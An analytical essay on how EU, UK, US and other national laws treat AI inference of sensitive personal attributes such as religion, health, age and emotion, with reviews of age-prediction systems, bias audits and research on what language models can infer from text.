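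The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets but none for consent, although explicit consent can make the same processing lawful under the GDPR. The Commission considers that the ban narrows what data protection law would otherwise allow. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the AI Act also states that it does not affect the GDPR, and asks for guidance on how the two fit together. The question could arise even for a harmless app that guesses users' ancestry from selfies they upload.

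The act covers providers outside the EU who sell there, so a developer has good reason to stop its model from inferring these six attributes from faces and voices for European users. Some developers have copied the ban into terms of use that apply worldwide.

### Emotions at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban, too, as limited to biometric data. It therefore covers a company that monitors its teams' moods through their faces and voices on video calls, but not a manager who pastes a colleague's emails into a chatbot and asks whether the colleague is angry.

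The guidelines count it as emotion recognition to conclude that an employee is happy, but not to note that the employee is smiling. A call centre may use voice analysis to track anger in its customers but not in its staff. The ban on tracking staff also covers job applicants. A system that warns a pilot about fatigue is lawful because fatigue is a physical state. An employer may not use a system to detect burnout or depression among staff, even with good intentions, because the Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. A language-learning app that reads emotions is lawful at home but unlawful if a school requires its students to use it.

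The act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The systems are unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and employees and students have little power to object. Only the second reason explains why the ban is limited to workplaces and schools, since a system that misreads employees will misread customers too.

This ban is harder to turn into a list of off-limits attributes because whether an inference is lawful depends on the relationship between the people involved, which a model often doesn't know. A developer could avoid the problem by blocking all inferences about emotion, but a voice assistant would then have to ignore that a caller sounded terrified.

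### When a guess counts as sensitive data

The GDPR covers the text-based inferences that the AI Act does not restrict. Article 9 restricts the processing of data that reveal religion, health and the other attributes it lists, and the CJEU has broadened the meaning of "reveal" in three rulings.

*Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, arose in Lithuania when OT, the head of a publicly funded environmental protection body, refused to file an online declaration of interests and the country's ethics commission found a breach of the law. The court held that Article 9 covered a partner's name even though the name revealed sexual orientation only by deduction. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" race or religion but to data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and the court rejected the possible reading that the second group needs a more direct link.

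*Meta Platforms* (2023), case C-252/21, dealt with weaker evidence than OT's case, where the deduction was nearly certain. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook's owner to stop combining users' accounts, without their consent, with data about their activity on other websites and apps. Some of those sites, such as gay dating services or the pages of political parties, relate to an attribute in Article 9. The court held that collecting data about a user's visits to such sites and linking them to the user's account is processing of sensitive data if it allows information about a listed attribute to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to find it out. The court added that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. This is a problem for anyone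 who stores chat logs, which can contain both kinds of data.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), case C-21/23, a competitor sued a German pharmacist for selling medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. The EU Court of Justice held that a customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine are health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. The medicines required no prescription, so a buyer might have wanted them for somebody else. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the court, had thought the orders were not health data because they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health.

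Together, these rulings mean that a European business that has a model guess a colleague's religion is very likely processing sensitive data, even if the guess is wrong. It needs the colleague's explicit consent or another exception in Article 9. British law has diverged. The ICO's test depends on whether the business intends to infer the attribute, while the CJEU considers intent irrelevant, and CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind British courts.

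None of the three cases settles how weak a clue can be. A stranger can infer something about a buyer's health from an order for a hay fever remedy, but rather less about a writer's religion from a post that mentions a crowded mall before Maghrib. The court has not distinguished between the two.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed so far

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A leaked draft would have largely undone the three rulings. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that Article 9 would have applied only to data that directly reveal an attribute, so attributes that a company inferred by profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have been covered automatically. Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier firm that tracks its employees' work phones and notices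 that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the firm could have kept its guess about the employee's health and used it in promotion decisions.

The Commission removed this change before publishing its proposal. Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* that Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved". As of December 2026, the three rulings stand.

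The part of the package that amends the AI Act became law on 27 July 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendment lets providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary. This permission previously covered only high-risk systems.

The part that amends the GDPR is still a proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the Council and the Parliament can start only after that.

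The member states want a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets by accident. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies could not collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an earlier draft from May, stated that the exception should not cover sensitive data that a company collects through users' prompts. If the final law keeps that limit, the exception might cover a colleague's religion that a model had memorised from a web page, but not messages that a user pasted into a prompt.

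The same proposal would confirm that companies may process personal data for AI without consent, on the basis of their "legitimate interests". noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by Max Schrems's privacy campaign group, argues that this would let AI companies' profits override the right to data protection almost automatically. KIberblick considers the change less drastic because companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they process.

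### Sensitive data in other countries

Many countries have lists like Article 9's, but the entries differ. The table gives the main list in each statute, plus any relevant attributes that South Korea and Japan add in supplementary orders.

| Law | Sensitive data | Attributes that a company infers |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 9 | racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or belief, union membership, genetics, biometrics, health, sex life, sexual orientation | covered, under the court's rulings |
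| Turkey: Law 6698, Article 6 | race, ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, sect or belief, dress, membership of associations, foundations or unions, health, sex life, convictions, biometrics, genetics | no express rule |
| Saudi Arabia: Personal Data Protection Law, Article 1 | racial or ethnic origin, religious, intellectual or political belief, convictions and offences, biometrics, genetics, health, unknown parentage | covers data "revealing" origin or belief |
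| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 28 | biometrics, religion, "specific identity", health, financial accounts, movements, all data about children under 14 | open list, based on the harm that misuse could cause |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Articles 5 and 11 | racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinion, membership of unions or of religious, philosophical or political organisations, health, sex life, genetics, biometrics | covered if processing reveals the attribute and could harm the person |
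| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 23 | ideology, belief, union or party membership, political opinions, health, sex life, genetics, criminal record, biometrics, race or ethnicity | no express rule |
| Japan: Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Article 2 | race, creed, social status, medical history, disability, criminal record, having been the victim of a crime | the regulator's guidelines exclude mere clues |
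| India: Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | none | no separate rule |

Religion and health are the only attributes on all seven lists other than India's, if South Korea's "belief" and Japan's "creed" count as religion. Race is not on all seven because China's statute does not name it. The twelve equality laws in the previous section all name race, sex and religion, so religion is the only attribute named by every law in both comparisons, again excluding India's. Sex is on none of the privacy lists, presumably because few people consider it secret.

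Turkey lists dress as sensitive data, so a record of what someone wears is sensitive even if no one infers anything from it. The Turkish phrase is *kılık ve kıyafet*, which English versions of the law translate as "appearance" or "clothing". The entry makes sense in a country whose universities long excluded women in headscarves. The EU's approach to biometric categorisation is nearly the opposite, since it leaves scarves out. Under a strictest-common policy that took the Turkish entry literally, a model could not describe what the people in a photograph were wearing, even for a blind user who asked.

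Saudi Arabia's list includes data indicating that one or both of a person's parents are unknown, which carries a heavy stigma there. A European or American developer drawing up their own list would probably not think to include this. They would probably put sexual orientation near the top, but the Saudi list omits it, even though a correct guess can expose someone to prosecution in Saudi Arabia.

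Under the Japanese regulator's guidelines, information that merely allows a guess about a sensitive attribute is not itself sensitive. One example is buying or borrowing books about religion. The guidelines likewise treat skin colour as a clue to race, not as information about race. The CJEU's reasoning in *Lindenapotheke* points towards the opposite approach in the EU. The Japanese guidelines address the clues rather than the guess, so they do not fully settle whether a business "obtains" a person's creed when its model guesses it. They also define "social status" as a position that people cannot easily leave through their own efforts, which fits caste well.

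Brazil and China both use potential harm to help determine what the law covers. Brazil extends its protections to any processing that reveals a sensitive attribute and could harm the person. China's law lists examples of sensitive information, but the test is whether leaking or misusing the information could easily damage someone's dignity or endanger their safety or property. Ethnicity or sexual orientation could therefore qualify without being listed, but a developer would have to predict how a regulator would apply the test.

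Until the rest of India's 2023 data protection act takes effect, companies remain subject to rules from 2011, which, unlike the act, have a category of sensitive data. That category covers passwords, financial information, health, sexual orientation, medical records and biometrics. It omits religion and caste, the two attributes that an Indian surname most readily suggests.

### American state rules that name inferences

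The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and protections vary by state. StateScoop, a news site about state government, reports that states' definitions of sensitive data often don't cover inferences. Colorado, California and Washington are exceptions.

Colorado's privacy rules, in force since July 2023, define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Location data showing a visit to a mosque, for instance, become sensitive once a company uses them to infer religion. The company normally needs consent. For people over 13 it can do without consent if it meets four conditions:

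- the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer;
- the company deletes the inference within 24 hours of finishing the task;
- it does not share the inference with anyone, including its own contractors;
- it uses the inference only for the purpose it disclosed.

A chatbot can meet these conditions in some of its uses. If a user asks for recipes to break a fast, the assistant can assume that the user is observing Ramadan, suggest dishes and then discard the inference. Saving "user is Muslim" to long-term memory would break the second condition, so the company would need consent. A supermarket that runs its assistant on another company's model might fail the third condition from the start, because the inference passes through a contractor.

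California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information if a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, attitudes, intelligence or similar traits. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them internally from public sources. This right can help people discover inferences that a system makes without telling them, which a model's refusal to answer doesn't prevent.

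The Californian act also lets people limit how a business uses their sensitive information, which includes racial or ethnic origin, immigration status, religion, union membership, health and sexual orientation. The limit does not apply if the business handles the information "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". California, much like the ICO, treats purpose as decisive. Regulations in force since January 2026 require a business to assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer traits such as the health, reliability or ability of employees, students or applicants from systematic observation. The business may go ahead if it can justify the risk.

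Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from non-health data, expressly including inferences made by algorithms or machine learning. The act applies only to health information, but it lets individuals sue, whereas Colorado leaves enforcement to public officials.

### Whether inference makes the category unworkable

In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that no version of these rules can work well. He starts with the story that the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. If a law protects only information that is sensitive on its face, a company can get around it by buying or collecting innocuous data and inferring the sensitive information from it. If the law also protects data from which someone could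 infer a sensitive attribute, it covers groceries, addresses, entertainment habits and nearly everything else. Solove concludes that it becomes almost impossible to determine which data are sensitive.

Consent works no better in Solove's account. Target's customers knew they were revealing what they had bought, but not that their purchases revealed a pregnancy. Solove builds on Solow-Niederman's *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), which argues that people cannot anticipate which of their data need protection once machine learning can draw conclusions from seemingly irrelevant details. Machine learning can also use data about some people to predict facts about others who may not have consented.

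Some of Solove's evidence is weaker than it looks. Solove cites research as showing that Facebook likes can be used to identify people's race correctly 95% of the time and their political party 85% of the time. Those figures come from a 2013 study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, and they measure how often a model could tell apart two randomly chosen users, one from each group. Random guessing would score 50% on that test, and a score of 95% does not mean that the model could identify any single user's race with 95% accuracy. Solove's argument does not depend on high accuracy, however, particularly in the EU, where even a wrong guess can count as sensitive data.

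The best reply is that lawmakers can restrict inference without restricting the underlying data. Selling lotion would not count as handling health data, but calculating a pregnancy score would. Colorado's rules already work roughly like this, and a company can comply because it knows which scores it calculates. Tech Policy Press' *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* similarly argues that regulation should cover the capability to infer as well as the data.

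This reply removes much of the difficulty, but not all of it. A retailer's system could learn to send nappy coupons to a cluster of shoppers without anyone labelling the cluster "pregnant", just as a model could leave pork off a dinner menu without stating the colleague's religion. A rule that depends on purpose would probably not cover either case. The CJEU's rule, which ignores purpose, might cover both, but it would also be overbroad in the way Solove describes.

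Solove also objects that the categories are arbitrary and have no coherent theory behind them, according to an abstract on TeachPrivacy of Solove's 2024 article *Data Is What Data Does*. The reply doesn't address this objection, and the differences between the national lists give it some support, since no obvious principle would include union membership but exclude debts. Solove would replace the categories with rules based on harm and risk. A model following such rules would have to judge who is asking and why, and it usually has only the user's word for either.

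## Laws and duties that require an attribute to be known

Nearly every law compared so far protects religion or restricts data about it, but Northern Ireland requires employers with more than ten staff to record their employees' "community background", meaning whether they come from the Protestant or the Catholic community. The requirement is meant to expose discrimination in hiring. Employers normally ask, but if an employee doesn't answer, the employer may legally infer it from clues such as the person's surname, address or school. A model that always declined to infer religion could not help with this.

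### Age checks for children

Many equality laws prohibit age discrimination, but child-safety laws increasingly call for online services to find out users' ages. In Britain these rules are compatible because the Equality Act's rules on services protect only adults from age discrimination, so a website may turn children away.

Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), guidance from the British communications regulator, explains that any service that allows pornography must use "highly effective" age checks. Asking users to type in a date of birth does not count, but the regulator names seven methods that can qualify. Five rely on existing records or documents: open banking, photo ID, credit cards, mobile-network checks and digital identity services. The other two estimate age, one from a person's face and one from their email address.

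Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million age checks on a sample of 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The UK government plans to ban under-16s from certain social media from spring 2027, so services will have to tell 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds as well as children from adults.

Ofcom is much less keen on guessing age from behaviour. Four social media services in its analysis use such guesses as their first layer of protection. Ofcom compared the number of users each service treated as children with its own estimate of how many children used the service, and in some cases the service's figure was consistently lower. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates include visitors who weren't logged in. Ofcom nevertheless has "serious concerns", and tells services to replace or supplement these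 systems unless they can show that the systems work. Better accuracy also wouldn't eliminate the delay in protecting children, because the system has to monitor a child's use of the service for a while before it can guess that the user is a child.

*Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists generative AI systems among the services covered by the country's codes, alongside search engines, social media and app stores. The codes for chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. According to eSafety, a companion chatbot must either be unable to generate sexually explicit material or use appropriate age checks. A company can therefore comply without knowing anyone's age, by blocking this material for all users. eSafety says a company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

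In the United States, the duties vary by state. Texas requires pornography sites to verify age, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2025. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* cites California's SB 243, a 2025 act on companion chatbots, as a reason for chatbot companies to adopt age checks. The incentive is weaker than that suggests, because the act's special duties towards minors, such as reminding them to take a break every three hours, apply when the company "knows" that the user is a minor. A company that never tries to find out may therefore have fewer duties.

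### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of the user's conversations. The estimate can override a date of birth the user has given. It can also change, so an adult may be moved to the under-18 version after using the adult one for months. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer version.

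Since August 2026, that version has been ChatGPT for Teens. It reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, role play that is sexual, romantic or violent, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It may also limit some features and has no advertisements. The user keeps the account and can still use it to study or write.

An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor can verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy it may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. This corrects the error, but the user has to submit a selfie or an ID to fix a prediction they never requested. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults placed in teen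 mode objected to this requirement. Judging age from a selfie is also a guess, though probably a better one than judging it from the hours at which someone chats.

OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rate. The best available figure comes second-hand from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million under-age users a week, that would be 12 million children. The figure does not cover adults classed as minors, an error that could affect more people because ChatGPT has far more adult users. If it has a billion weekly users in all and the system misjudged only 2% of the 900 million adults, 18 million adults would be put in teen mode.

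Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts lack the long history of an ordinary teenager's account, so this result can't be used to calculate an error rate. It is still odd, because the testers had stated their age and the system didn't need to infer it. This probably happened because the chatbot is separate from the system that sets the account's age category. If so, a developer could forbid the chatbot to guess ages in its replies without changing age prediction.

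### Measuring discrimination

A single email can sometimes be evidence of direct discrimination, but indirect discrimination is usually visible only when someone compares groups. To make that comparison, a company has to know who belongs to each group.

Suppose a company uses a model to shortlist 264 of 1,000 job applicants. The overall selection rate is 26.4%, which reveals nothing about fairness. Now suppose that 700 applicants are white and 300 are not:

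| | White applicants shortlisted | Other applicants shortlisted | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 | 185 of 700 (26.4%) | 79 of 300 (26.3%) | 1.00 |
| Possibility 2 | 210 of 700 (30%) | 54 of 300 (18%) | 0.60 |

Both possible shortlists add up to 264, and without ethnicity data the company cannot tell which is its own. Under American regulators' 1978 rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so the second shortlist would need a defence. EU law has no fixed threshold, but a court deciding whether a rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage will often want the same comparison. The American rule lost some of its force in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but individuals can still bring them under the civil rights statute.

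Tests of face-analysis software need group data too. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru labelled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament by sex and skin type and ran them through three commercial gender classifiers. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Finding that gap required the labels, and the researchers assigned the skin types by looking at the photographs.

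The AI Act makes an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets. A developer may therefore label a set of faces by race to check that each group is well represented, but may not sell a system that assigns a race to each customer who walks into a shop. The GDPR may still bar the developer from holding the labels, because racial origin is sensitive data.

That depends on the AI Act's recently widened permission to use sensitive data against bias. Under Article 4a, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) inserted, every user of the permission has to meet these conditions:

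- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
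- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test, National Law Review reported, and they did. The condition about other parties may cause trouble for a small employer that wants a hosted model to guess its applicants' ethnicity for an audit, because the employer would be sending the data to the model's host. For most systems, the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, do have that obligation, but the same regulation postponed it to December 2027 at the earliest.

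Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of data about religion, but not data about sex or age. An employer in the EU can therefore test its shortlists for bias against women far more easily than for bias against Muslims.

There is fairly good evidence that companies lack demographic data. Holstein and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed 267, and found that many teams had no demographic information about the individuals in their datasets. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus and colleagues (2021) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to personal data, while others, in fields such as hiring, were legally required to collect demographics. The obstacles included privacy law, the difficulty of defining categories, and the difficulty of getting meaningful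 consent. Interviews can't show how much of the shortage each obstacle causes, partly because a company that doesn't want to know its own selection rates can cite privacy law as the reason it lacks the data.

In the United States, the rules on asking loan applicants their race and sex differ by type of loan. Mortgage lenders must collect both so that regulators can look for discrimination. For most other consumer credit, lenders generally may not ask, a rule meant to keep race out of lending. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigated car loans, it therefore had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. In 2013 the lender Ally agreed to pay $98 million over car loans that, by those estimates, had cost minority borrowers more.

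### Adjustments, pregnancy and distress

British employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, such as a quieter desk or different hours. The duty doesn't apply if the employer didn't know about the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know, so an employer with plenty of clues can't escape it by ignoring them. A manager might show a model a few weeks of a colleague's messages and ask whether the colleague might be ill. The manager could be trying to meet this duty or looking for a reason to get rid of the colleague, and the request would be the same either way.

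Shops and other services have a different duty, to plan for disabled customers before any particular one arrives. A chatbot can often do the equivalent by offering everyone plain language or larger text, without guessing who needs it.

Medical questions are harder to answer in a way that suits everyone. Since 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration has advised against taking ibuprofen and similar painkillers from about 20 weeks of pregnancy, because they can damage the baby's kidneys. If a user mentions a 20-week scan and later asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back, a model that declines to infer pregnancy might give the standard adult dose. Target also inferred pregnancy, from purchases of lotion and vitamins, but here the inference benefits the person it is about.

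Distress is harder to detect, and some laws require chatbots to respond to it. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and Australia's codes require crisis and mental health information. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that after the launch of the teen version, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made in tests. A ban on inferring mental health would probably lead to more missed referrals. The institute also tested alerts to parents. Explicit discussion of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating triggered no alert on more than a dozen new accounts, but accounts with weeks of such conversations did trigger alerts. An alert is a more serious step than a referral because it reveals the teenager's state of mind to someone else.

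The AI Act's medical and safety exception for emotion recognition at work also depends on why the inference is made. Reading a frightened expression can be lawful in therapy but unlawful in a performance appraisal. The exception doesn't cover screening staff for depression, so employers in the EU, who have a duty to accommodate disabled staff, may not use this software to identify them.

### Whether asking is enough

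For pregnancy and medicines, inference is mostly unnecessary because the organisation can ask. The model can ask whether the user is pregnant, or say that the answer changes if they are. The second option is often better, since it protects a user who doesn't yet know that she is pregnant and doesn't require anyone to disclose anything. The model still needs some sense of when the warning is relevant, because people would soon learn to skip it if it appeared with every question about back pain.

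Asking users their age works badly, at least where a child has a reason to lie, which is why Ofcom rejects self-declaration. Requiring proof works better than asking or guessing, but it intrudes more on privacy because everyone would have to produce a document, including adults whom a behavioural model would have classified correctly without one.

For bias testing, it is usually best to start by asking people directly. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish selection rates by sex and race, and the city does not let auditors infer missing answers. This keeps wrong guesses out of the results, but it also leaves out everyone who declined to answer, and those people may differ from the rest. Northern Ireland does allow missing answers to be inferred.

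Data on how people describe their own race can miss discrimination based on how others perceive it. Hosts on Airbnb, the home-rental service, see a guest's first name and photograph, and a biased host acts on the race they suggest. For Project Lighthouse, Airbnb had an outside partner record the race that people would perceive from these names and photographs, and kept the results separate from individual accounts. In 2022 it reported that US guests perceived as white succeeded in booking 94.1% of the time, and guests perceived as Black 91.4%.

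### Pairing the attribute with a purpose

A plain list gives one answer for each attribute: decline or don't. The laws in this section need two answers for the same attribute.

| Attribute | A purpose that the law requires or allows | A purpose that the law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Age | keeping children off pornography sites (UK) | choosing between job applicants without justification (UK) |
| Religion | monitoring a workforce for discrimination (Northern Ireland) | sorting people by their faces (EU) |
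| Ethnicity | comparing selection rates (EU) | deciding who gets selected (EU) |
| Disability | making adjustments at work (UK) | rejecting an applicant (UK) |
| Emotion | therapy or safety at work (EU) | appraising staff from their faces or voices (EU) |

Putting age on the list prevents the model from helping with the first purpose, while leaving it off allows the second. Making the list longer or shorter only trades one kind of mistake for the other. A workable entry has to name both an attribute and a purpose, for example "do not infer religion in order to assess an individual applicant". The strictest-common policy is a problem here because it combines every country's restrictions but ignores every country's duties.

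For age checks and bias audits, a developer could reasonably argue that these duties fall on services, so a separate system can infer the attribute while the chatbot declines. Neither task has to happen in a conversation. A separate system doesn't solve the problem for the user with the sore back, whose clues and question both reach the chatbot.

A model also can't verify the purpose of a request. A recruiter who wants to avoid Muslim applicants can say that the request is for an audit. Restricting what the model returns can reduce the need to trust the stated purpose. An auditor needs the selection rate for each group, not each applicant's religion, so a model could process the whole file and return only the totals. A recruiter could still find out each applicant's religion by uploading one CV at a time, so the tool would also need a minimum group size. An age check can likewise return only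 "under 18" or "18 or over", without the estimated age. Adjustments at work are harder to protect in this way, because the manager has to know which colleague needs, for example, a quieter desk.

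## Experiments on what models infer and whether they can stop

A list of off-limits attributes is useful only if models can infer those attributes and developers can stop them from doing so. Most of the evidence on both points dates from 2023 or later.

### Reddit profiles in 2023

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. They gave nine models 5,814 comments posted between 2012 and early 2016, taken from 520 public Reddit profiles. In one example, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for that manoeuvre.

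The researchers read the profiles themselves and labelled eight attributes wherever they were fairly certain. The table shows how often GPT-4's first guess matched their label.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4 matched |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
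| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. Sex was both the easiest attribute to infer and the most common. If each attribute counted equally, first-guess accuracy would fall to 81%.

These figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which nobody checked with the Reddit users. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and could use search engines. GPT-4 could do neither, so its agreement with them is impressive. But the study can't show whether GPT-4 was better than the human labellers, because it counts every disagreement as the model's mistake. The difference in price and speed was clearer, as the researchers estimate that the models did the job at a hundredth of the price and 240 times as fast. The researchers chose forums where people tend to reveal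 personal attributes, so an arbitrary comment would probably reveal less.

None of the eight attributes is on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the study offers no direct evidence about religion, health or sexual orientation.

The models seldom declined. Google's refused 10.7% of requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off an unrelated safety filter.

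### What newer models can do

Some models can now identify a text's author from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which had never made the reviews or their authorship public. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. For people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year, Fable 5.2 was right 69% of the time. When it reported confidence of 25% or higher, it was right 87% of the time.

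A model's success at identifying a writer depends on how much of that person's writing was probably in the training data. Opus 5.5 didn't identify the author for any of the 91 stories by writers it didn't know. The risk therefore falls mainly on people who have published a lot online. A list of off-limits attributes doesn't fully protect them, because a model that declines to guess an anonymous writer's religion might still name the writer, and the user could then look up the religion. None of the statutory lists of sensitive data compared earlier includes a person's name.

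Photographs can also reveal attributes of the person who posted them, even when nobody is in the picture. In 2024 Tömekçe and colleagues tested seven models on such images, and the best model inferred the poster's attributes correctly about 78% of the time. A guess based on somebody's furniture involves no biometric data, so the EU's ban on biometric categorisation would not cover it. OpenAI has published scores from tests of its own models on voices.

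Much simpler programs can pick up some of the same signals. For *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) converted over a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers to predict the writers' gender, age, country or personality type from them. The writers had stated these attributes elsewhere on the site. The researchers compared each classifier with always guessing the most common answer, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The average gain was 0.25 for gender, 0.25 for being American, 0.24 for being under 25, and between 0.20 and 0.23 for four personality traits.

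Those gains are only a modest improvement on tossing a coin. In an evenly split group, always giving the same answer scores about 0.33 on this measure, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. A gain of 0.25 over the first baseline is therefore a score of roughly 0.59. The researchers also kept only the most promising combinations of forum and trait, and some comments stated the attribute outright. The study is decent evidence that comments contain a signal, but it gives little support for relying on that signal to classify a particular person.

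A forum's topic did not reliably predict what its comments revealed. Gender was not especially easy to predict from forums about feminism, while forums about personal finance revealed a good deal about their members. A developer who blocked guesses only in conversations about sensitive topics would miss many of these clues.

Newer models still make mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a case study of six frontier models that misjudged an author's age. Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were right, and explaining their reasoning did not lead them to correct the error. The study also cites a 2025 benchmark by Berman and colleagues, in which eleven models attributed quotations much more accurately for some races and genders than for others, mostly when they had to work from indirect evidence. A model's average accuracy can therefore hide frequent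 errors about some groups.

### Guesses from questions without clues

Panda and colleagues gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, including the cruise question from which a model concluded that the writer was a well-off white woman. They asked the models to infer five attributes of each writer, each with two possible values: male or female, Black or white, high or low socioeconomic status, urban or rural, and high or low education.

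GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost never did. Across the models, most guesses described a man who was white, prosperous, urban and well educated. Larger models did not consistently guess less often, which suggests that the guessing rate depends more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's size.

Some models were cautious only about the best-known attributes. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but guessed the writer's education on over 95% of questions. A developer who tested only for guesses about race and gender would have missed the guesses about education.

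When the researchers added an instruction to abstain, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, although some models still guessed education. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date. The comparison is still good evidence that developers can stop a model from stating baseless guesses, sometimes with just an instruction.

### Reading attributes from a model's activations

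A model that no longer states its guess about an attribute may still represent that attribute internally. Researchers check for this with probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's activations as input.

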